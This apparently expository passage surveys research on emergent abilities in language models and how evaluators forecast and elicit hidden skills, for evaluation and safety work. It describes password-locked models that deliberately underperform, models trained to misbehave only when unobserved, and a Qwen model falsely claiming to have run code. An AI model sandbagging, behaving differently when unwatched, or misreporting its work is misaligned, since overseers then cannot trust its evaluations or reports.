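Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when a skill appears. They used Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs of each size, each with a different random seed. The makers of Pythia had saved copies of the models throughout training. In one task, the model saw a list of numbers whose last entry was 9, then the same list without that entry, and had to predict the 9.

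All the models with 160 or 410 million weights learned to do this, but at smaller sizes some training runs never did. The successful models learned it at different points in training, with larger ones learning it earlier on average. In each of them, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause this jump.

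The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention fairly evenly across earlier tokens. Afterwards, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token the model needed to copy. Researchers call such patterns sparse because each head concentrates its attention on a few tokens.

To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues recorded them in the copy saved just after the jump and inserted them into the copy saved just before it. Inserting the patterns from 16 heads gave the earlier copy most of the later copy's performance. The earlier copy could apparently do the rest of the task already, and mainly lacked the ability to find the relevant tokens. Calling this a latent capability would still be a stretch, because an evaluator at the time could not have copied attention patterns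 from a later model that did not exist yet.

The researchers also built artificial tasks in which they knew which inputs a model should attend to. In one, each output depended on 8 of 16 inputs, and a small model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the right inputs, it learned the task in fewer than 1,000 steps. Longer inputs made such patterns harder to learn, while extra attention heads helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern.

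A model reading a column of text also has to pick out a few earlier tokens from many, so the ability to read layouts may appear in a similar way, but Baherwani and colleagues did not test layout reading. Their language tasks were simple, and they say they don't know whether the findings apply to harder skills or to models with more than a billion weights.

Sudden gains like these can occur while the loss falls smoothly. Each skill affects only a small share of tokens, so learning one barely changes the average loss. If a model learns thousands of skills at different times, the small drops add up to a nearly smooth curve. Baherwani and colleagues favour this explanation, which other researchers had proposed earlier. It also fits the Qwen experiment, where the overall training losses of the 80 copies formed one smooth cluster while their losses on MMLU questions split into separate groups.

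### Skills that ordinary prompts cannot reach

A model may learn a skill some time before ordinary prompts bring it out. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) reports this in small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The training images showed large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and the prompts were numbers that specified colour and size. The researchers then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. To draw one, a model had to change colour and size independently.

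In some of the five training runs, the model learned to draw small blue circles reliably from ordinary prompts after about 8,000 steps, and in the others it never did. Park and colleagues also tested copies saved during training, either by strengthening the part of the model's internal representation that stood for "blue" or by exaggerating the colour in the prompt itself. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, but not earlier. So even in the runs that eventually succeeded, the model could draw the circles for about 2,000 steps before it did so reliably from ordinary prompts.

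The obstacle seems to have been the part of the model that interprets prompts. When the researchers took this part from a fully trained model that responded to ordinary prompts and put it into copies from earlier in training, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same point as the other two methods.

Park and colleagues found a similar gap with photographs of celebrities. The training data showed women only without hats. Over 2 million training steps, the model never learned to produce a woman with a hat from an ordinary prompt, but internal steering could make it do so from around step 500,000.

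The researchers suggest that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities suddenly, before ordinary prompts can elicit them. Their evidence is limited, since most of it comes from 32-by-32-pixel images with two or three properties, each with two possible values. Requests to language models are rarely so easy to break into parts. The researchers also knew which concept to strengthen because they had designed the task around it. Still, exaggerating the prompt required no access to the model's internals, so a user could have found that method by accident.

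### How far ahead can forecasters see?

The hardest skills to forecast are those on which every existing model scores at chance, because there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got around this by fine-tuning existing models on the task. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher loss than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt, so the skill shows up in weaker models. More fine-tuning examples move that point further. Snell and colleagues described the relationship with a formula:

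*E*(*D*) = *k* (log *D*)^α + *C*

Here *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and *E* is the loss at which the skill appears. The researchers estimate *k*, α and *C* from the data. They then set *D* to the handful of examples that would go in a prompt, which gives the loss at which a future model should show the skill without fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted the formula to copies of OpenLLaMA 3B saved during training, which scored at or near chance when prompted normally, and checked the forecasts against the 7B and 13B models. On four benchmarks, the forecast loss was within 0.1 of the true value. To test how far ahead the method could forecast, they refitted the formula without the more advanced copies. It could forecast the skill in models trained with 4.3 times as much compute for MMLU and 3.9 times for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only about twice as much for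 the other two benchmarks.

This range is far too short to have covered the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which spanned a thousandfold difference in compute but were limited to tasks on which the smaller models already did better than chance.

They also tested the method on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which the best LLaMA 2 model solved 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the skill would appear in a model with about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this against. They also don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning may bring out a skill that is already there or speed up the learning of a new one.

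Another approach pools results from many model families and uses the correlations between them to predict how a new model will perform. This avoids having to train a series of models, but differences between the families can make the predictions misleading. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that training on the tested tasks makes performance look more predictable. Newer models may have had more of this training, so a trend over time can reflect preparation for the test as well as general progress.

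Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) made the broadest check of forecasts from loss in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

Forecasts are more accurate when developers keep the training data the same. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same data to equal loss have similar capabilities even if they differ in size, architecture or the way they divide text into tokens. But developers often change the data from one generation to the next. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in training data, and the second version began to beat chance on MMLU at a higher loss on the same test text. Their method still correctly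 predicted which version would beat chance first.

Predicting when a skill will arrive also requires forecasting when models will reach the necessary loss, and the rate at which loss falls can change. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal loss measurements and proposed the measure as a shared way for developers to track progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from these data that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025. Since early 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, so someone who had extended the earlier trend would have expected this year's progress to take about seven years. This does not refute scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data rather than dates.

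### Forecasts need a named task

All these methods of forecasting a skill require someone to choose a task first. Researchers need examples of the task, often a few hundred, to fine-tune a model, and they need scores on it to compare model families. To give partial credit, someone must write the questions and decide what counts as partly correct. Wei and colleagues suggested looking for future abilities among the dozens of BIG-Bench tasks that no model could yet do, but acknowledged that researchers probably do not know all the tasks that models can already do from a prompt.

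Developers can forecast a model's overall loss without naming a task, but they can't use that forecast to predict which skills the next model will gain. For instance, Kelsey Piper noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify who wrote an unpublished text. To forecast that ability, someone would have had to think of testing for it, then collect enough unpublished texts to measure how often weaker models named the right writer.

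## How can evaluators bring out an ability they suspect?

An evaluator who suspects a particular ability can start by rewording the prompt, which takes very little effort, and go as far as retraining the model. The stronger methods need more computing power and more access to the model. They also make success harder to interpret, because enough training can teach a model a skill it didn't already have.

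### Changing the prompt

Evaluators who reword a prompt assume that the model can already do the task and that something about the first prompt got in the way. The instructions may have been ambiguous, or the format unlike anything in the training data. Details about the user can also affect the answers. In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that some models gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated. Evaluators can rewrite prompts by hand or have another language model suggest and test new ones.

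A prompt can also give too much help. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt does not itself supply the capability. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French–English dictionary.

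Trying many prompts also makes a high score by luck more likely. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with each prompt. If the errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 61% by chance alone. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI bodies in nine countries and the European Union, therefore tells evaluators to divide their questions into separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the total for comparing prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

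Worked examples in the prompt show the model which task the evaluator means and what an answer should look like. The examples need to be correct, and correct ones can be hard to get if no person can do the task well.

Longer reasoning helps when a model can do the steps a task requires but has too little room to work through them, as with GPT-3's arithmetic. Many current models let the user set how much they reason before answering. In PlanarBench, allowing one model to reason at length more than doubled its score. The gains can continue up to very large token budgets. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AI Security Institute test in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so scores from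 the test are a lower bound on what the models can do.

### Counting repeated attempts

A model that usually fails may still succeed if someone lets it try often enough. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all *k* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Evaluators call the measure pass@k.

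The formula applies to one task at a time, because the same average score can result from unreliability or inability. A model that averages 1% because it has a 1% chance on every task will solve about 63% of them with 100 attempts at each. More attempts won't help a model whose 1% average comes from always solving the same few tasks and never the rest. The attempts also may not be independent, since a model given the same prompt repeatedly can make the same mistake each time.

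An evaluator may count a model's best attempt if the person using the model could recognise it and could keep trying after failures. Someone attacking a program can run each attempt and see whether it works. But a person who asks for an unfamiliar laboratory procedure may have no way to tell which of 100 answers is right, and a burglar who sets off the alarm on the first attempt can't keep trying. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* therefore recommends counting many attempts when this is relevant to the threat, as in coding. In other cases it allows weaker techniques that score only one answer, such as the model's most common answer or one that some procedure chooses from several.

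Scoring a model by its best attempt makes no sense on a multiple-choice test, because a model that guesses at random among four options will pick the right one at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time.

OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate, *p*. At $5 an attempt, a model with a 1% success rate costs $500 per success on average. That may be cheap for a criminal, even though a 1% success rate looks reassuring.

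### Tools and agent software

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several ways to extend what a model can do without changing its weights. Evaluators can give it a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. They can also run it inside software that makes it plan, act and revise its work over many steps, or have several copies criticise one another. The institute cites research that found elicitation techniques produced gains comparable to those from training with five to twenty times as much compute.

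Small differences in the software around a model, which OpenAI calls the harness, can determine whether an ability appears at all. A harness that saves the model's progress and retries failed actions may let it finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler one. GPT-5.5, for instance, did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long session to keep relevant details available.

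When a model succeeds with tools, the success is evidence of what the whole system can do. If the model sends every sum to a calculator, correct answers are little evidence that it can do arithmetic itself, though this doesn't matter to someone who only needs the answers. To find out how much the model contributes, an evaluator can run a weaker model in the same harness as a control.

### Changing activations or weights

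An evaluator with access to a model's internals can steer the model by changing its activations while it runs. In a common version, the evaluator records the activations for two sets of prompts, one that brings out the desired behaviour and one that doesn't, then adds the average difference to the model's activations on a new prompt. This assumes that the ability corresponds to a reasonably consistent pattern of activations and that the two sets of prompts isolate it. Both assumptions held for the image models that drew small blue circles, but an evaluator can't count on either with a real language model.

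Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make good answers more likely. The evaluator supplies demonstrations, which the model must be able to imitate. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that human demonstrations may be the wrong target, because people may be worse at the task than the model or may use methods that don't suit it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. Training those agents to work like the humans might have made them worse.

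In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or person scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the task, so the model can find a method that no person would use. But the scorer must be able to tell good attempts from bad ones, and the model must occasionally succeed for training to have anything to reinforce.

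### Tests on models with a hidden skill

Researchers can test these methods on model organisms whose hidden skill they already know. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model of about 7 billion weights to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

The researchers hid four main skills: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining what was wrong with code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. For the first three, which require long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The exam questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a whole solution.

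The fine-tuned models did almost as well without the password as with it on code, mathematics and exam questions. They fell well short when explaining faulty code, regardless of the number of demonstrations used in training. The researchers had originally trained that skill with reinforcement learning, which raised it to a higher standard than fine-tuning on the reference explanations could. Fine-tuning on demonstrations that matched the model's own way of answering recovered almost all of the skill.

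Poor demonstrations were a more serious problem. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama-7B. The locked models then did better than Llama-7B, but often far worse than they would have with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an evaluation Anthropic had published earlier that year, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an older Claude. If Claude 3 was capable of much more than the older model, this method might not have shown it.

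The researchers also tried several forms of reinforcement learning. In one, the model answered 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the skill at writing and explaining code, as long as the locked model's visible performance was good enough to start from. It worked poorly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that was very bad at the task. If a model gets one problem in a thousand right, a round of 640 attempts has only a 47% chance of including a correct answer, so nearly all of the 64 answers selected would be wrong. When the researchers trained a model to produce random tokens unless given the password, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

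In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) tried to recover hidden skills from ordinary password-locked models and from models where circuit breaking had made the skills harder to recover. Circuit breaking disrupts a model's internal representations in chosen situations. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from the circuit-broken models. Combining methods tended to help, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

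Skills that nobody hid on purpose may be harder to find. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do well on the tasks before hiding that ability, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. They also trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, which gave reinforcement learning a better start than it might have with a real model. To check whether fine-tuning had hidden the ability only superficially, they trained tiny models from scratch with the password included throughout. Those models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small.

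### Did the training bring out the skill or teach it?

If a real model fails a task but succeeds after fine-tuning on 1,000 demonstrations, it may already have had the skill, or the demonstrations may have taught it. This ambiguity doesn't arise with password-locked models.

The difference between eliciting a latent skill and teaching a new one matters for safety because someone with a few examples and a small budget can do the first, while the second usually takes more data and expertise. An evaluator who mistakes teaching for elicitation gets a false positive, and the developer may then restrict a model that was no more dangerous than its predecessor.

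As a precaution, evaluators can train the model on different tasks from those in the test. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to misbehave when it sees the date 2024. Even GPT-2 could probably learn this, so success after direct training wouldn't show what the model could do before. But if the training tasks are too different, they may not bring out the skill.

When the researchers locked both code and mathematics in a password-locked model, training on demonstrations of one could unlock the other, even when the two had different passwords. Examples of code can't have taught the model much mathematics, so this is good evidence that the model already had the mathematical skill. But training on a subject outside the locked set was not very effective at unlocking the locked subjects.

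Another approach is to limit how much training can change the model. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models while allowing only a small number of randomly chosen parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mainly its weights) to change. Changing 10 to 100 parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and changing thousands to tens of thousands could recover 95% of it. The pattern held across types of task, model sizes and model families.

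A rough calculation shows why so few parameters can't hold much of a skill. If each parameter takes 16 bits, ten of them can hold 160 bits, about as much as 20 characters of plain text. That is enough to point the model towards something it already knows, but not to explain how to solve mathematics problems. The argument is weaker for 10,000 parameters, which could hold as much as a 20,000-character document.

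### Measuring what the model learned

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure how much useful information a model takes from its training examples. They start from the loss, which they treat as the number of bits needed to tell the right answer to someone who already has the model's predictions. This takes one bit if the model gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 2, and eight bits if the probability is 1 in 256.

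During the first pass through the training data, the researchers record the loss on each example just before the model trains on it. They add up these losses and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost once training has finished:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* is the trained model's average loss on new examples. EDL stands for excess description length.

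Suppose two models both start at a loss of eight bits and finish at one bit after 100 examples. The first drops to one bit after a single example, so its losses add up to 8 + 99 = 107 bits, and its EDL is 107 − 100 = 7 bits. The second improves steadily, so its losses average 4.5 bits and add up to 450, and its EDL is 350 bits. Training looks like it elicited an ability in the first model but taught one to the second. An evaluator who compared only scores before and after training would see no difference between them.

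A single example can have such a large effect because the model may already know several ways to respond and only need to learn which one the evaluator wants. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably get the answer "4", "2 × 2" or "A simple addition problem". One demonstration is enough to rule out the last two.

Teaching a model a skill often requires showing it many separate pieces of information. If a skill depends on 50 facts, and each training example contains one of them at random, the model needs about 225 examples on average to see them all. Examples can become more valuable as the model gets closer to having seen every fact, so the EDL per example rises. Donoway and colleagues treat this rise as a sign of teaching.

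The measure also helps evaluators avoid mistaking memorisation for learning that generalises. If the training answers are random, a model may memorise them, but its predictions on new examples do not improve, so EDL stays around zero. A model that first has to learn an answer format can show misleading early progress, so the researchers recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. They also caution that EDL depends on the training procedure, so an evaluator comparing two models should train both the same way.

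These examples are simplified models of learning. A companion study, *Bits That Count* (2026), tested the idea on real language models with arithmetic, reading comprehension, science and reasoning problems. It found that elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

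Many real skills probably fall between these two cases. A model might be able to do every step of a task but not combine them, and it could learn to combine them from only a modest amount of information. Whether this is called elicitation or teaching makes little practical difference if anyone can do it with 20 examples. The amount of data and computing power needed may be more useful for a safety decision than the label.

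### Comparing models while training only a few parameters

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned restricted training into a test. They fine-tune a model on obvious examples of some behaviour, usually for 100 steps, while changing only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. They then divide the final score for that behaviour by the score after training all those parameters. A value near one means training the small fraction produced about the same score as training them all.

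The number is hard to interpret by itself, because some behaviours are easier to learn than others. The researchers repeat the procedure on a similar model that they believe lacks the behaviour, or on the same model with a different behaviour. If the suspected behaviour is already present, learning it should be easier than learning in these controls.

The researchers first tested limited-parameter fine-tuning on five versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, that they had trained to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their responses. One version ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, and another left out obvious risks. Fine-tuning distinguished these models from well-behaved controls, which ten standard ways of provoking bad behaviour had failed to do. The difference was usually clearest when fine-tuning changed 3% to 10% of the parameters. The method also worked on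 seven models that other researchers had built from Qwen3-14B, even though the fine-tuning examples did not exactly match the hidden behaviours and were only related to them.

The researchers then studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma3-27b-it, an open model from Google, tends to produce emotionally distressed text after several exchanges with a user. Training 15% to 25% of its parameters was enough to bring out about as much of this text as full training did. Training the same share was not enough for two control models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct.

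Kane and colleagues also compared different behaviours in the same model. Gemma learned to express distress when they trained 5% of its parameters, but it needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the suspected behaviour was falsely claiming to have run code. A large automated search had already found prompts that caused this, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of parameters trained, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours.

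Gemma's threshold for distress was 15% to 25% in one experiment and 5% in the other, so evaluators can't rely on a fixed cut-off. The Qwen comparison may also have a weakness, because developers usually train models not to abuse users or recommend drugs, and that training might make those behaviours harder to learn even if the model already had some tendency towards them. Greek and birds are better controls in this respect, because developers have little reason to train against either.

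Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often the method gives false positives or false negatives, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. An evaluator has to suspect a behaviour and write examples of it before testing. A positive result does not show which prompts trigger the behaviour. Evaluators also have to try training several fractions of the parameters, because every model learns the behaviour if the fraction is too large and none does if it is too small.

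The method tests behaviours more than skills. Any of these models can write an angry sentence when asked, and the question was how readily it would do so unprompted. To adapt the method for a skill such as finding software flaws, evaluators would need control models of similar general ability that definitely lacked the skill. No such control may exist for a new leading model.

### Eliciting a skill without human answers

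Fine-tuning on human answers can limit a model to what people know. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* by having a model create its own training labels. The tasks required a judgement, such as whether a claim was true or which of two replies was more helpful.

Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels that fit together. It scores a possible set *D* with this formula:

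*U*(*D*) = α*P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

*P* is high when the model can confidently predict each label from all the others. *I* counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct, and α sets the balance between *P* and *I*. Without *I*, a model could get a high score by giving everything the same label.

The search starts with a few randomly labeled examples, typically eight. It then picks another example, asks the model to label it given the existing labels, and fixes any contradictions. The search keeps a change that raises the total score and may also keep one that lowers it, though this becomes less likely as the search goes on. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor set of starting labels. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels it produced.

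Before this training, the models often did no better than chance on three benchmarks, even with a carefully designed prompt. Afterwards, they did as well as models trained on the correct labels on the two benchmarks covering mathematical solutions and common misconceptions. On the third, which compared the quality of replies, they beat models trained on labels from human workers. Wen and colleagues found these results suspiciously good, so they repeated the work with the labels removed from their files. One of the researchers also reproduced the results separately with different code and a different model.

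The method also worked on a task that people find hard. The model read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which was more likely to be the man's. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The model reached 80% after training on its own labels, the same as after training on the correct ones. An evaluator who relied on human labels would have considerably underestimated the model's ability.

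The method can bring out only distinctions that the model already treats as relevant to the task. To show this, the researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing, because nothing in the question indicated that the sun mattered.

It also leaves a problem for anyone looking for skills beyond human ability. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers could tell that 80% of the answers about them were right. If nobody knows the correct answers, an evaluator can get a model to give consistent judgements but may have no way to check whether they are true.

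### How much effort is enough?

An evaluator can nearly always try another prompt or spend more on computing, so guidance on elicitation needs a stopping point. OpenAI sets that point at the strongest credible setup that a capable user would reasonably use. It asks outside evaluators to test its models at least once through Codex, its own agent software, and to report the harness, the budget and the cost. If performance is still rising when they stop, they should report the score as a lower bound.

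The AI Security Institute also matches its effort to the person it is worried about. A lone criminal may be unable to build a system of several cooperating agents or judge whether a technical answer is correct, while a well-funded group could do both. Redwood Research suggests comparing the testers with the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more labour and skill than all the lone terrorists who might use a model.

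That comparison holds only for a while, because outsiders keep publishing better methods. If the developer keeps the weights private, it can repeat the tests as methods improve and add restrictions if the results get worse. Once it has published the weights, it can't withdraw them, and no team of testers can anticipate everything the research community might discover later. People who download the weights can also fine-tune the model, so tests that use only prompting would be far too weak.

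NAAIMES mainly asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, how much reasoning they allowed, how many attempts they counted and whether safeguards were on. It also warns that the company running a model may serve a degraded version, for example by storing the weights less precisely. Evaluators should first check that they can roughly reproduce the developer's published scores.

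Outside evaluators often lack the access they need to follow the best advice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. An evaluator who can only send prompts cannot steer activations, and can fine-tune only if the developer offers a service for it. In *The Elicitation Game*, fine-tuning was the only method that worked for the hardest skills.

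## How can evaluators search for abilities nobody has named?

Elicitation depends on knowing what to look for. An evaluator who rewords a prompt has a task in mind and needs a scoring rule to tell whether the new wording helped. Even limited-parameter fine-tuning requires examples of the suspected behaviour. An evaluator looking for an ability that nobody has named has no task, scoring rule or examples, and has to get ideas from sources such as another model, a systematic list of conditions, a comparison with an older model, or the people who use the model.

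### Having one model invent tests for another

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The two can be copies of the same model. The procedure is a loop:

1. The scientist receives a random sample of tasks from an archive, which at first contains only trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
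2. It proposes a new kind of task and writes a short program with specific questions, instructions and a way to score the answers. It also checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times, reasoning step by step. Consistent success counts as a discovered capability and consistent failure as a failure mode. The task then goes into the archive.

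If a task has a single correct answer, a program marks it. Otherwise GPT-4o acts as the judge.

With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new kinds of task at about ten cents each, ranging from puzzles and programming to interpreting legal texts. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online. But when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat", it failed to replace "dog". About 20% of proposals still counted as new at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks.

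Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the automatic scores. When the automatic judge was wrong, it more often passed a bad answer than failed a good one. Agreement was also lower on tasks that people rated very difficult, where a surprising ability would matter most.

One success that Lu and colleagues highlight may be a mistake of this kind. The task was to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views. The object was five units tall, including a triangular top of three units, which suggests a pyramid on a block. GPT-4o answered that it was a square pyramid with a height of three units and a total height of five, which is impossible for a plain pyramid. The task was also faulty, because the front view seemed to show a square four units high under the triangle, which would make the object seven units tall. GPT-4o had invented the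 task and answered it, and it also judged open-ended answers.

### Searching through prompts

Evaluators can also choose a broad kind of behaviour and search for ordinary prompts that cause it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to write such prompts. When the target behaviour was hallucination (false statements presented as fact), the prompts produced it 85% of the time.

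Rare behaviours are hard to search for because nearly every attempt fails in the same way. Suppose one prompt produces a harmful reply once in a billion responses and another once in a million. If a search program tries each prompt a thousand times, it will almost certainly get no harmful replies from either, so the results won't show that the second prompt is more promising.

In June 2025, Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published a way around this problem. According to the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, they sample responses from a separate "proposal" model. If the proposal model writes a reply showing the behaviour, researchers can calculate how likely the target model is to write exactly that reply. The target model's chance of showing the behaviour in any form must be at least that high. This lower bound rises as the prompts improve,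 even before the target model has shown the behaviour. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page that profiles the lab, the search found previously unknown behaviours in open models, including encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

A year later, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models, with over 175,000 transcripts. One search method had access to the model's internals and gradually evolved prompts towards a behaviour, while the other generated and tested huge numbers of prompts. The researchers then ran each successful prompt many more times to estimate how often the behaviour occurred, which ranged from 1% of responses to nearly all.

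The researchers had named broad categories in advance, such as models harming users or misrepresenting their own actions, but had not predicted the details. For instance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about sacrificing a passenger in an overcrowded lifeboat, and the researchers don't know why.

Automated searches also find mistakes in the scoring. An early version of the judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as a positive case. A search that rewards whatever the judge accepts will produce more and more of these false positives, so people reviewed the transcripts and revised the judge's instructions over several rounds.

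The same search found Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's false claims to have run code. Kane and colleagues saw no sign of them with their own test prompts before fine-tuning, so ordinary testing could easily have missed the behaviour. An evaluator who believed such a claim would credit the model with something it had not done.

However, making false claims about running code is a tendency rather than an ability. To search for unexpected abilities in the same way, researchers would need a judge that could recognise success at a task nobody had specified, which is much harder than recognising encouragement of self-harm.

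### Covering many conditions with few tests

Someone studying an unfamiliar animal's hearing might play tones at many pitches and volumes, without guessing in advance which sounds matter to it. An evaluator can vary the conditions of a test in the same systematic way. Take six harmless factors with five settings each:

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input format | Paragraph | Aligned columns | Comma-separated list | Code | Dialogue |
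| Language | English | Mandarin | Arabic | Swahili | Finnish |
| Task type | Find a fact | Count | Compare | Predict the next entry | Spot an error |
| Length in words | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Tools | None | Calculator | Python | Web search | File storage |
| Prompt style | Bare question | Polite request | Worked example | Step by step | Fictional story |

There are 5⁶, or 15,625, possible combinations. But 25 tests are enough to include every pair of settings from different factors. To construct them, let *a* and *b* each run from 0 to 4, which gives 25 pairs of numbers. For each pair, choose the settings as follows, keeping only the remainder after dividing by five:

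- Input format: *a*
- Language: *b*
- Task type: *a* + *b*
- Length: *a* + 2*b*
- Tools: *a* + 3*b*
- Prompt style: *a* + 4*b*

For example, if *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, the settings are 1, 3, 4, 2, 0 and 3. The model has to spot an error in a 1,000-word Swahili text arranged in aligned columns. It is told to work step by step and has no tools.

Each test includes 15 pairs of settings, one for each pair of factors. The 25 tests therefore have room for 25 × 15 = 375 pairs, which is exactly how many there are, so each pair appears once. No smaller set of tests could cover every pair, because any two factors have 25 pairs of settings and each test includes only one of them.

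This design would be good at catching a skill tied to one input format, such as aligned columns. An evaluator who tested only paragraphs would miss that skill. Five of the tests use aligned columns, each with a different language, task type, length, set of tools and prompt style. If the model did well on those five and badly on the other 20, the format would be the obvious explanation.

A skill that needs two particular settings appears in only one test. If it works one time in ten, a single run will probably miss it, but 20 runs have an 88% chance of showing it at least once. Running every test 20 times takes 500 runs, far fewer than 15,625. A success would leave 15 pairs of settings as possible causes, which the evaluator could narrow down by changing one setting at a time.

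The design would miss most skills that require three conditions together. Suppose a model can handle aligned columns in Swahili only if it can run Python. The single test that combines aligned columns with Swahili provides no tools, so the model fails. The 25 tests cover 500 of the 2,500 possible combinations of three settings. A similar construction can cover all of them in 125 tests, the minimum possible.

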